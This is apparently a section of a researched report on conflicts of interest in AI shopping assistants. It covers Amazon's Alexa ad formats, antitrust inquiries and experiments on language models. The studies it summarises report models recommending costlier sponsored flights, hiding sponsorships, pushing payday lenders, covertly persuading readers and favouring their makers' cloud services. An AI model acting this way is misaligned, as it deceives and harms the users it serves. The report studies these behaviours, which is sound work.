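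In a separate suit filed on 31 August 2026, the FTC and 22 states allege that Amazon secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. If they are right, Amazon misled the companies that paid for sponsored positions, but that would not mean it favoured its own products over theirs.

### What Congress investigated

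The House Judiciary Committee's *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020) covers voice assistants more than any of the court cases do. The Democratic majority's staff wrote it after a 16-month investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, in which they collected nearly 1.3 million documents. They concluded that all four companies had abused their power, but took no position on how enforcement agencies should resolve individual cases.

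Amazon told Congress that its software "does not consider profitability" when choosing which offer gets the Buy Box, but congressional staff cited an internal Amazon document from 2010 that suggested profitability had been a factor. A seller also described offering the same product both with and without Amazon's logistics. The software gave the Buy Box to the offer that used Amazon's logistics, even when the other was 7% cheaper. One seller's test cannot rule out that the software did so because customers value reliable delivery, though this seller said that Amazon's deliveries were often slower and less reliable.

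The staff recommended that Congress consider separating dominant platforms from businesses that compete with their customers, or requiring equal treatment. They compared this to a 1906 law that stopped railways from carrying goods they had produced, after some had favoured their own coal over coal from independent mines. The main bills against self-preferencing lapsed at the end of 2022 without a vote by the full House or Senate.

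In a letter of 9 March 2022, the House Judiciary Committee (2022) accused Amazon of misleading it and asked the Justice Department to investigate possible obstruction of Congress. An Amazon lawyer had testified in 2019 that the company did not use individual sellers' data to compete with them and that its search algorithms did not favour its house brands. The committee contrasted this testimony with news reports, including The Markup's analysis of search results.

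Amazon attributed the reports to "key misunderstandings and speculation". Its outside lawyers told the committee that internal investigations had found no evidence of employees regularly and intentionally misusing sellers' data, but Amazon refused to hand over the records. The referral concerned whether Amazon's statements were truthful, not whether the underlying conduct broke competition law, and it did not oblige prosecutors to bring charges.

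On search results, Amazon's testimony and The Markup's findings could both be accurate if the search algorithm ignored brands and Amazon reserved the first position separately. (The committee noted that a literally true statement can still be misleading enough to count as obstruction.)

### The evidence on Alexa and Siri

At a hearing in July 2020, Representative Jamie Raskin asked Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, whether the company had trained Alexa to favour Amazon products. Bezos said he didn't know, but "it wouldn't surprise me if Alexa sometimes does promote our own products." His concession does not show how often Alexa did this or whether the products were worse.

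The House staff relied partly on figures from Bain's comparison of private-label brands' share of recommendations with their share of sales, a method that exaggerates any bias. The staff also cited a 2018 *New York Times* report that Alexa answered "buy batteries" with AmazonBasics. That report covers only one request, and Alexa's answer may depend on the customer and the day.

By Amazon's own figures, independent sellers made 58% of sales on its website but only 42% of sales through Alexa. Amazon explained that people mostly use Alexa to buy household goods such as paper towels and batteries, for which its own offers are "particularly competitive". The staff thought this "demonstrates the problem", because shoppers rarely compare prices for such goods.

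The gap is compatible with both accounts. It also concerns who sold the product, not who made it, so a Duracell pack that Amazon buys wholesale and resells counts as Amazon's sale. Finding out whether Alexa favoured Amazon as a seller would require comparing voice and website orders for the same products, and even a large difference would not show that Alexa favoured Amazon Basics.

The staff also described the reverse, with Amazon using its shop to pressure companies to promote its assistant. One device manufacturer told them that Amazon had repeatedly brought up its power to remove the company's product from the shop if Amazon's services were not prominent enough on the device. An internal Google message contained a similar claim about companies that did not support Alexa. Both accounts come from businesses that stand to gain from restrictions on Amazon.

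Apple did not let people replace Siri as the default assistant on its devices, and Siri used Apple Music and Apple Maps by default. Until a 2019 software update, Siri opened an Apple alternative even when the user named another company's music service, according to a submission to the subcommittee. This is harder to defend than an ordinary default because the user had already chosen a service. Apple may not yet have built the connection to other services, but it also decided which connections developers could build.

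Spotify complained to the European Commission about Apple in March 2019, and Spotify's restricted access to Siri was reportedly among its grievances. In March 2024, the Commission fined Apple more than €1.8 billion for preventing music apps from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions outside its App Store. The decision did not settle whether Apple had unlawfully used Siri to favour its own music service.

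## Do language models put a sponsor or their own maker ahead of the user?

Researchers can test how naming a sponsor changes a language model's recommendations, which nobody outside Amazon could do with Alexa. A company that builds an assistant on a language model gives it standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message and the user normally never sees. Researchers can write their own system prompt naming any sponsor, such as Duracell, then repeat the same request hundreds of times and count how often the model recommends that brand.

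Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, used this method on 23 models from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. They first listed seven ways in which an assistant can serve the company running it at the user's expense:

1. It recommends the dearer of two equal products because the seller is a sponsor.
2. It suggests a sponsor when the user has asked to buy from somebody else.
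3. It lies about the sponsored product or embellishes it.
4. It does not mention that a product is sponsored.
5. It leaves out a flaw in the sponsored product.
6. It sends the user to a sponsor's service for a task it could do itself.
7. It recommends a sponsor whose product would probably harm the user.

Each of these behaviors breaks at least one of the norms that the philosopher Paul Grice set out for cooperative conversation, such as telling listeners what they need to know. Some also resemble advertising practices that the FTC considers deceptive.

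### Two flights to Mumbai

In the main experiment, a customer asked a booking site's assistant for a flight from New York to Mumbai. The model saw two flights with similar schedules. One cost between $500 and $699, and the other, from a sponsoring airline, cost between $1,200 and $1,500. The sponsored flight cost about $750 more on average. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random for each trial, so an airline's reputation could not explain the results.

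The system prompt encouraged the model to favour sponsors but did not require it. One version read, "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". Two other wordings gave similar results. Many models can either answer at once or work through the problem in writing first, so each model answered 100 times for every combination of customer type and reasoning setting.

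Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight over half the time. The table shows results for five of the newer models in this experiment and two others. Ranges cover richer and poorer customers and the reasoning settings tested.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Raised it after the customer had chosen another airline | Hid the sponsorship when raising it | Suggested a payday lender to someone short of money |
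|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% | Over 60% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 31–99% | 61–76% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% | Over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

Claude's 28% is an average of its results with and without extended reasoning. It never recommended the sponsored flight with extended reasoning, which implies that it recommended that flight more than half the time without it.

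Newer and larger models served the customer better in the Claude and Gemini families, slightly better in the GPT family, and worse in the other four families.

One could object that a booking site is entitled to promote its partners and that a model that complies is doing its job. Wu and colleagues reply that the instruction was only a suggestion, so the result reflects each model's default. A model could also have followed the mildest wording, which asked it to "prioritize displaying" the sponsors' flights, by listing the sponsored flight first and recommending the cheap one. But when the models had to answer immediately, the prompt told them to give a flight suggestion and nothing else, which left no room for a second option or a note about sponsorship. That setting is closer to a smart speaker naming one pack of batteries than to a chatbot showing and discussing several flights.

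### What the customer can afford

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers with high-status jobs, such as neurosurgeons, and to 49% of those in poorer circumstances, such as fast-food workers. Reasoning widened the gap, mainly by raising the rate for richer customers by about 17 points. Claude 4.5 Opus treated the two groups almost the same. Gemini 3 Pro had a large gap, although the paper's figures for it range from 47 to 74 points.

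The two groups differed in their circumstances as well as their income. The richer customers were flying to concerts, holidays and a professional retreat, while the poorer ones had problems with landlords or sick relatives. A model might have treated these emergencies differently whatever the customer earned.

A follow-up experiment isolated money better. Wu and colleagues told the models how much the customer had, from $400 to $200,000, and whether the site earned a commission of 1%, 10% or 20% on the sponsored ticket. They then described each model's choices with a formula for the probability that it recommends the sponsored flight:

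P = σ[α + β × (cₙ − cₛ) / w + γ × r × cₛ]

Here cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and ordinary flights, w is the customer's wealth, and r is the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula assumes that both flights are worth the same to the customer and earn the site the same basic profit, so these amounts cancel out, leaving the customer's extra cost as a share of wealth and the site's commission in dollars. An extra $750 is 15% of a customer's wealth if they have $5,000, but less than 0.4% if they have $200,000.

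The coefficient α measures the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsor, β measures how much the customer's extra cost reduces that tendency, and γ measures how much the commission increases it. The paper reports α as the probability of a sponsored recommendation when cost and commission are both average, and scales β and γ to show the effect of a one-standard-deviation change.

For GPT-5.1 with reasoning, α is 0.33, β is 0.81 and γ is 0.35. The probability falls from 33% to about 18% when the burden on the customer is one standard deviation above average, and rises from 33% to about 41% when the commission is one standard deviation higher.

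For most models β was positive, while γ was often close to zero, so they were more sensitive to what the customer could afford than to what the site would earn. The human adviser in Inderst and Ottaviani's model favours the sponsor more as the commission grows, but many of these language models favoured the sponsor about equally often whether the commission was 1% or 20%. A sponsor would therefore gain little by paying more unless the company running the assistant also changed the assistant's instructions.

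The formula fits the models' choices loosely. On the paper's measure of fit, where 0 means cost and commission explain nothing, GPT-5.1 with reasoning scores 0.10 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.27. The coefficients also mean little for a model that almost always makes the same choice. Claude 4.5 Opus's coefficients are all zero because it never chose the sponsor in this test, and Grok-3 has a γ of 229 in one setting because it nearly always did.

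The models sometimes recommended the expensive flight even when the customer could not afford it. They did so 21% of the time on average when the customer could afford only the cheap flight, and 32% of the time when the customer could afford neither. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models had inferred that an unaffordable flight would not sell, which would also explain why they recommended the expensive flight less often when the customer could buy the cheap one.

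### Interrupting a purchase

In the second experiment, the customer asked to book with a specific airline that was not a sponsor. Mentioning an alternative at this point may be helpful if the alternative is better, but the sponsor's flight cost more than twice as much on average. Every model mentioned it at least some of the time. For Claude 4.5 Opus with poorer customers, the paper's text gives a rate of 28%, but its table of results gives 56%.

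Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but the models favoured sponsors through emphasis and omission. When Grok-4.1 Fast raised the sponsored flight, it described that flight more favourably than the customer's choice about 95% of the time, whereas Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. Most newer models stated the price, but the models overall failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. Claude's result is the strangest, because it described the flights evenly but hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship, even though nothing in the system prompt told it to hide this.

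The figures on hidden sponsorship need more caution than those on recommendations, because another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each reply disclosed the sponsorship clearly. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on other models and had three models judge the same 1,000 replies. Two judges found hidden sponsorship in about a third of all replies, while the other found it in only 5%. The judges agreed much better on whether a reply had mentioned the sponsored flight at all.

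The third set of experiments covered tasks other than booking flights. When asked for help with a mathematics problem, every model tried to solve it, but Claude 4.5 Opus also mentioned a sponsoring study service in 25% of replies and Grok-4.1 Fast in 47%. GPT-5.1 never did. But when a user in financial trouble asked for advice and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, GPT-5.1 suggested them 71% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. The system prompt had asked for promotion only when it was "necessary for the user's benefit".

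Maier and colleagues found even higher rates for payday lenders: 96% across ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and 100% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. But they counted any reply containing the lenders' names or a phrase such as "payday loan", including warnings against such loans. After reading 30 replies, they estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%. That sample is too small to support so precise a figure, because even if it contained no warnings, the true share of warnings could be close to 10%.

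A model can protect the user well in one situation and badly in another, so testing only one situation can mislead. Claude 4.5 Opus's behavior was exemplary in the payday loan test but near the bottom in the disclosure test.

### The effect of instructions

In all these experiments, the models were responding to instructions from the company running the assistant. In the flight experiments, the sponsors changed at random, so no model's maker could have trained it to favour them. The results show how readily a model helps a company steer its customers, but not that OpenAI or Google built in a preference for anyone. The experiments also did not test products in use, where the instructions may differ and software may keep adverts separate from the answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently, as models within each family did in these experiments.

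Telling a model to put customers first does not reliably stop it from favouring a sponsor. Wu and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to act only in the customer's best interests. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though the rate seldom fell to zero. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it much more often in all but one case, whichever side the added sentence favoured, and their rates often rose above 90%. Wu and colleagues do not explain why. A company that sincerely tells its model to put customers first could therefore end up steering them towards the sponsor more, and it would find out only by testing.

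Customers can also reduce sponsored recommendations through their own instructions. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the customer's message and counted how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight. Across the ten open-weight models, the rate was 47% without a request. It fell to 20% when the customer asked the assistant to act as an independent adviser, and to 4% when the customer told it to disregard instructions to favour sponsors. Asking it to list the flights in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one reduced the rate to 1%. With GPT-4o, that last request cut the rate from 45% to zero, whereas a sentence in the system prompt about putting the customer first cut it only to 26%.

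The paper's title credits the table, but the customer had also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. A simple rule to do that, without a table, worked almost as well, at 2%. This is a good defence for someone who wants the cheapest flight and knows the assistant might be biased. It is less useful to someone who wants advice because they cannot say what makes one product better than another. A table would also be awkward on a smart speaker without a screen.

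The new tests confirm the main finding on models that Wu and colleagues had not used, with rates for the sponsored flight from 17% to 81%. But these percentages depend heavily on how the replies are judged. The same replies from the ten open-weight models gave an average of 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge, and an early version of the software that cut off the judge before it could answer produced a rate of 5%. Maier and colleagues' formula for GPT-3.5 also appears to match the original less closely than they suggest. They compare their base value of 0.81 with the original 0.86, but theirs appears to be on the scale used inside the σ function, where 0.81 means a probability of 69%.

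Models respond differently when they learn about a sponsorship from the shop's page instead of the system prompt. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those the platform endorsed. This fits with the flight results if a model treats the system prompt as an instruction from the company deploying it and a label as information about the product. A badge such as Amazon's Choice might therefore sway an agent more than an advert.

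An agent that takes no instructions from a sponsor can still serve its user badly if the shop is designed to mislead. *CAVEAT* (2026) places agents in simulated shops with one product that is best for the user, then changes the shop's incentives. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a related test of personal agents, reports that the share of best purchases falls sharply when the shop uses tactics such as sponsored placement, preselected bundles and charges that appear late in the purchase.

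### Do people follow the advice?

Biased recommendations affect users only if users act on them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

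| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, described neutrally | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 41% | 10% |

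Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, and putting sponsored books first in the chatbot barely raised the rate above that. The chatbot displayed its suggestions side by side, so the first book didn't have the advantage that the first pack of batteries has when a smart speaker reads out the options. Almost all the extra influence came from what the chatbot wrote.

The chatbot influenced people mainly by playing down the alternatives. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them in a flat sentence or two. It rarely made things up. Labels did not change how the chatbot argued, and the drop in sponsored choices from 61% to 56% was not statistically significant. This supports the doubts about disclosure in the earlier experiment with the jar of coins. Readers can see from a label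 which book is sponsored, but not that the chatbot has undersold the others.

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether the persuasion left people with books they did not want. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, about 5% of the people the chatbot had tried to persuade changed their minds and took the dollar. Most of the steering seems to have moved readers between books they liked about equally. All the books came from lists of readers' favourites and cost $10 or less, so there were few bad choices to make. The result is therefore weak evidence about choices such as a flight that costs $750 more than an identical one.

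Unlike Wu and colleagues, Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the models, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The studies' designs explain why. In Wu's study, a booking site only encouraged the models to favour sponsors, which clearly left the customer worse off, and some models mostly declined. In Salvi's, a bookshop ordered the models to persuade readers, who lost little by agreeing. Models may differ in how much they will harm a user when only encouraged to, and differ much less in how well they can sell a decent book when ordered to.

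### Adverts in ordinary conversation

People also ask chatbots for help with things other than shopping, and may not expect a product recommendation when they do. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots. The first had no adverts, the second put undisclosed adverts in its replies, and the third labelled them. Someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app.

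Half the people who received adverts, labelled or not, did not notice any advertising language. The adverts made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many of the tasks, but many participants preferred its replies and found them friendlier and more helpful. This is encouraging for a provider weighing extra income against lost customers. It may not last, because someone who uses a chatbot every day for a year might become suspicious if it keeps mentioning the same app.

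In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, only 22% of people reported any bias when the chatbot was trying to persuade them without labels. This figure is hard to compare with Tang and Shin's because Tang and Shin asked about advertising, while Salvi and colleagues asked about bias or promotional steering. The setting may also matter, since a branded app in a diet plan stands out more than praise for a book in a bookshop.

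Both experiments used chatbots that the researchers had told to promote something. Zac and Gal report on the competition policy site ProMarket that people who shopped with a chatbot spent more even when it had no such instruction. They gave each of 265 participants €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some participants used ordinary search, some used ChatGPT or Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to push more expensive products.

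Participants who used any of the chatbots spent more than those who used search. The increase was largest with the altered ChatGPT, at more than €1 on average, or at least 7% of the budget. The products had similar user ratings in all four groups. Chatbot users also trusted their tool less and found the task harder than search users did, so greater trust does not explain the higher spending.

According to Zac and Gal, Amazon's search tends to show best sellers, whereas the chatbots highlighted well-known brands, which often charge a premium. This can happen without a sponsor, because famous brands appear more often in the text models learn from. It could raise a household's spending without earning the chatbot's provider anything, in which case it is a bias but not a conflict of interest. It becomes a conflict if the provider earns a percentage of each sale, because the provider then has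 little reason to correct the bias.

User ratings are a rough measure of quality, however. A T-shirt from a known brand might last longer, which a buyer who rated it after a week could not know. The preference for known brands may also be weaker for products whose differences are easy to describe, such as laptops with different specifications, than for black T-shirts with similar listings. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models overwhelmingly chose familiar brands when the products were otherwise identical, but the preference disappeared as soon as the products differed in quality.

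### Recommending the maker's own products

None of these experiments tested whether a model favours the company that made it. Dubash and Friedler (2026) tested this in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*. They had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank the companies' models for tasks such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with results on standard performance tests. On average, the models ranked their own makers' products 0.2 positions higher than those results justified, and OpenAI's models showed the strongest bias.

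A bias of 0.2 positions is equivalent to moving up one place in one of every five rankings. It is small, but it appeared at all three companies, so a shared belief that one of them makes the best models cannot explain it. The performance tests are an imperfect standard because they leave out price and reliability. A model may also have learned more about its maker's products than about a rival's, and that familiarity alone might lead it to recommend them.

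Models that write software offer a more important test. A programmer who asks for code to store files or transcribe speech often gets code that relies on a particular company's paid cloud service. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell such services, and Amazon and Google also make models. A cloud service can bring in money every month for years, so a single recommendation may be worth far more to its provider than one for a pack of batteries.

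An early test found that language models had a strong bias towards services from Google and Amazon, whichever company had made the model. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models about 17,000 programming requests and analysed more than 590,000 answers. When the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote code for speech recognition, it used Google's services 99% of the time. Some models also replaced services that were already in the user's code. When one of the researchers asked Gemini to fix a bug in a program that used a free speech tool, it rewrote the program to use Google's paid service.

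That incident looks like self-preferencing, but a model from another company might have made the same substitution. One has to compare how often Google's models choose Google with how often unaffiliated models do. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, made this comparison with ten models whose makers sell competing services or have close ties to a company that does. The controls were three models with no known ties to those services, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. The bias is the difference between two shares:

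bias = model's use of its maker's services − average use of those services by the three controls

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, used Google's services in 47.0% of its answers. The three controls used them in 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9%, an average of 28.2%, so the bias is 18.8 percentage points. The researchers tested ten models on 20 kinds of software, all of them with single requests and then seven as agents that wrote ten-file projects.

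| Model | Services counted as its own | Bias on single requests | Bias as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft and OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft and OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | Not tested |
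| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | Not tested |

On single requests, six of the ten models favoured their makers' services by a statistically significant margin. Two did the reverse, and one of these, Nova-2 Lite, used Google's services nearly four times as often as those of its maker, Amazon. If the makers had tried to promote their own services, models from the same company would probably differ less. All seven models tested as agents showed a significant bias towards their makers.

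The two sets of results are compatible. On single requests, IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small used Google's services 42% of the time and IBM's only 3%, so it would appear to favour Google in Zhang and colleagues' test. But the controls used IBM's services only 0.2% of the time, so Granite still favoured its maker relative to them. The general preference for Google probably reflects how often its services appear in published code, and the smaller preference for the maker exists alongside it.

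Catal and colleagues checked some simpler explanations for the bias. Listing the alternative services in the request did not reliably reduce it. Asking for ten files at once did not by itself explain why the bias was larger in agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services 43% of the time when it wrote the same ten files in a single answer, compared with 79% when it worked as an agent. The comparison with other models does not establish the cause, though. A maker might train its model on its own documentation and code examples because it has plenty of them, and the researchers say that their results are not evidence of intent.

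The agents' early choices also carried over into later parts of their projects. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, it used Google's services in 90% of later files for unrelated tasks, such as translating a message after the first file had set up a messaging system. In matched cases, the controls used Google's services in only about 45% of such files. A developer who accepted the first file without much thought could end up with a project that would take weeks to move to another company. But using one company's services throughout can also make software simpler to run and pay for, and Catal and colleagues did not measure whether developers would have been better off using several companies' services.

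## Do advertising and the provider's own sales shape today's assistants?

In the experiments with flights and books, researchers told the models to favour a sponsor. Companies that run assistants for the public seldom publish the full instructions they give them. Outsiders have to infer what they can about those instructions from what the companies sell to advertisers, what they tell users and what the assistants recommend. Amazon provides the most evidence, because it has to explain its adverts to the sellers who buy them.

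Amazon earns money from Alexa for Shopping in several ways. It keeps the margin on whatever it sells as a retailer. When a customer buys from an independent seller, Amazon usually takes between 8% and 15% of the price and often charges the seller for storage and delivery. Sellers also pay Amazon to advertise. Amazon collects Prime subscription fees whichever products people choose.

The percentage fee gives Amazon a reason to want larger orders even when nobody has paid for an advert. A 15% fee comes to $6 on a $40 order and $9 on a $60 one. Advertising gives Amazon another reason to favour some products over others. In 2025 Jassy said that adverts in Alexa+ could help people discover things and also serve "as a lever to drive revenue", according to The Keyword's *Amazon explores bringing ads to Alexa+ AI assistant*.

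### Adverts in Alexa's answers

In August 2025, customers who asked Alexa+ for product recommendations could get "a mix of organic [unpaid] and sponsored options", according to Amazon Ads' *Alexa+ tests product discovery through conversational AI* (2025). At first this happened only on the Echo Show. Amazon has since added several ad formats, many of which appear in Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026).

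| Format | What the customer encounters | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored ads in Alexa for Shopping | Sponsored products and brands within a conversation | In use |
| Sponsored prompts | A suggested question in search results or on a product page, which the assistant answers | In use; advertisers pay per click since 25 March 2026 |
| Alexa+ Conversational Ads | A brand's message within a conversation on an Alexa device, as sound or a still image | In use |
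| Alexa+ Agentic Ads | An advert on an Echo Show through which the customer can order | In use since 23 June 2026 |
| Sponsored Services | A local business, such as a restaurant, among Alexa's suggestions | Planned for the last quarter of 2026; advertisers pay per result |
| Branded Conversations | An answer that draws on information from a brand | Planned for January 2027 |

In most of these formats, payment affects the answer by definition, because the paid product is part of it. In one of Amazon's examples, a customer says "show me mirrorless cameras" and a sponsored camera appears in the results. The customer can ask about it or tell Alexa to put it in the cart. Amazon tells advertisers that such adverts are relevant and useful, but its overview does not describe how Alexa identifies a sponsored option when it speaks, which was the weak point Bain noticed in 2017.

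The sponsored camera may be good, but *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024) found that the top sponsored results on Amazon's search pages were in most cases more expensive and of poorer quality than the top organic ones. Sellers' existing search campaigns are automatically eligible for Alexa for Shopping, so the same products can now appear in its conversations.

Sponsored prompts work differently because the advert is a question. Amazon's software writes it using the product's page, the brand's shop page and data from the seller's advertising campaign. If a shopper clicks on the question, the assistant answers it and the seller pays for the click. Amazon calls the feature a "virtual product expert", though much of its material comes from the seller. The seller may not have approved the question. According to Amazon Ads' *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026), Amazon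 enrols existing campaigns automatically and lists a prompt for the seller once someone has clicked on it.

Amazon reports that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with a prompt continue the conversation, and that seven in ten customers who buy after clicking a Sponsored Brands prompt are new to the brand. Amazon Ads cites both figures in its announcement that prompts will also appear in adverts on other companies' websites. Prompts seem to reach people who were not already loyal to the brand, but the figures don't measure how many would have bought it anyway.

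Agentic Ads go furthest towards completing a sale. In an example from Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026), a customer asks for dinner ideas on a Friday night and sees an advert for Papa Johns. Alexa suggests a large pepperoni based on the customer's favourite toppings from past conversations, then places the order. This is convenient for someone who wants pizza, but it may be less helpful to someone who would otherwise have cooked the food already in the fridge. Amazon and Papa Johns have little reason to have Alexa suggest cooking instead.

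With Sponsored Services, advertisers will pay for each quote request, call or food order. Releasebot's *Amazon Ads Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces Amazon's demonstration, in which Alexa answers a request for Italian food with three restaurants, one of them sponsored. Amazon has a reason to show restaurants people want, since it earns nothing from a sponsored listing that nobody orders from. But the payment also closely resembles the commission in Inderst and Ottaviani's model, where the adviser tends to favour the seller that pays more.

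On 6 November 2026, Amazon began letting a small group of American customers order from Alexa for Shopping by text message. It has not said whether adverts will appear in the service. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*, points out that a text has room for only a few products, so those few will get almost all the attention. The early Echo's spoken answers were limited in the same way.

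### Answers supplied by brands

Branded Conversations will let companies contribute to what Alexa says about their products. A brand can tell Amazon how its product differs from competitors', what needs it meets and what goes well with it. Amazon will combine this with the product's listing and the brand's shop page, and Alexa will use the result to answer customers' questions, such as what would solve a particular problem. Sostav.ru's *Amazon запускает новый рекламный формат* (2026), a Russian trade report on Amazon's announcement, says that the answers will be labelled as advertising and that customers will be able to see that the brand supplied information. Brands will receive figures on clicks, purchases and the return on their spending.

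Some of these answers should be better than any Alexa could give without the brand's help, since a printer's manufacturer, for example, knows which cartridges fit it. Amazon had already tried something similar in 2022 with Customers ask Alexa, which let brands answer shoppers' questions about features and compatibility. InsideHook's *Brands Are Now Invading Your Alexa Queries* warned at the time that the feature could make it harder to tell information from advertising.

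The line matters more when a customer asks which battery lasts longest. A brand can answer truthfully about its own battery and leave out a rival's better result. An advertising label would not reveal the omission, as with the undersold books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. Alexa would protect the customer better if it also gave the rival's figures, and Amazon could arrange this without the brand's agreement.

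### Does Alexa for Shopping make people spend more?

In October 2026 Amazon said that more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping in the previous 12 months. Jassy told analysts that American customers who use it spend 50% more per order than those who do not (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*).

The first figure shows that the assistant reaches a great many people. It presumably includes those who used Rufus before the merger. Customers can also ask the assistant questions in Amazon's main search bar, so asking one question may be enough to be counted. The figure therefore cannot be compared with the 2% of Alexa owners who reportedly bought something by voice in 2018, because that figure counted purchases.

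The 50% figure compares people who chose to use the assistant with people who chose not to, so the gap could arise even if the assistant changed no purchases. Suppose that routine orders cost $30 and orders that need some research, such as a vacuum cleaner, cost $90. If 10% of non-users' orders are the $90 kind, their average order is $36. People buying more expensive things have more reason to ask for advice, so suppose that the share among users is 40%. Their average order is then $54, which is 50% more.

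Spending per order can also rise without any increase in total spending. Two $30 orders a month cost the same as three $20 orders. An assistant that combines everything the household needs into one order might raise spending per order in this way, with fewer deliveries and at no extra cost to the customer.

Amazon could measure how much the assistant itself adds to spending by withholding it from a random group of customers for a few months and comparing their total spending with everyone else's. In Zac and Gal's clothing experiment, chatbots raised spending, but by at most a little over €1. Some of Amazon's 50% may therefore be due to the assistant, but the experiment gives no reason to think that most of it is.

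Amazon Ads (2026) also said that the assistant had more than 300 million users in 2025 and "helped drive nearly $12 billion in annualized sales", or roughly $40 per user per year. Like the "downstream impact" that once made the Echo look profitable, this sales figure depends on how generously the company credits its own product. It could include a purchase by a customer who asked one question about a kettle already in the cart.

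Even if the assistant caused people to spend more, they might be getting better products or buying things they had struggled to find. The figures are still relevant to the conflict between provider and user, because Amazon presents higher spending as a success and earns more from it. Its advertising revenue grew by 11% in the same quarter, less than analysts had expected, so it also has reason to look for more places to sell adverts.

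### What does the assistant recommend?

The largest study of Alexa for Shopping's choices comes from Autopilotbrand.com, a company that helps sellers get AI systems to recommend their products. In May and June 2026 it asked the assistant for the best product in a category, without naming a brand, and compared the suggestions with Amazon's results for the matching search term. A request for "the best queen mattress", for instance, corresponds to a search for "queen mattress". Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings* reports the results for 1,963 requests and 12,810 recommendations:

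- 63.9% of the recommended products were outside the top ten organic results.
- 40.9% did not appear anywhere on the visible results page.
- 14.3% had a sponsored listing on that page, and 83% of these also ranked organically.

MerchantSpring's *The Third Shelf* reports that the assistant's first suggestion was among the top ten organic search results about 55% of the time, but its eighth only about 18% of the time. In Dash and colleagues' experiment in India, about two thirds of the products that the older Alexa called "Amazon's Choice" or "a top result" were among the website's first five results. The studies covered different countries and kinds of request, but the newer assistant's suggestions seem to differ from the website's ranking at least as much as the older Alexa's did.

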